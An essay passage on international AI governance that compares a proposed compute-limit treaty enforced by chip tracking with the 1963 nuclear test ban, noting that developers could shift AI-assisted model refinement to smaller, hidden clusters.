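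*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the number of calculations used in AI training. Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking AI chips. Few companies make the most advanced chips and large clusters use a lot of electricity, so it would be difficult to hide a programme on the scale of today's biggest training runs. A smaller one would be easier to hide, and it would become more dangerous as developers learned to do more with each chip. The proposal also covers dangerous research, which inspectors couldn't detect by counting chips alone.

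The 1963 test ban shows what governments can do about such a gap. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect them from far away. They left out underground tests, which they couldn't reliably detect. The treaty ended most of the fallout from their tests, but the Americans and the Soviets each then exploded hundreds of bombs underground. A limit that covers only what the other side can see can therefore be worth having, but the participants may move the rest of their work out of sight.

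The first binding limits on AI would probably cover very large training runs and the release of finished models. Chinese and American developers could obey them and still use their existing models to write code, design experiments and refine the next model on smaller clusters, which is the self-improvement Amodei wants to limit.
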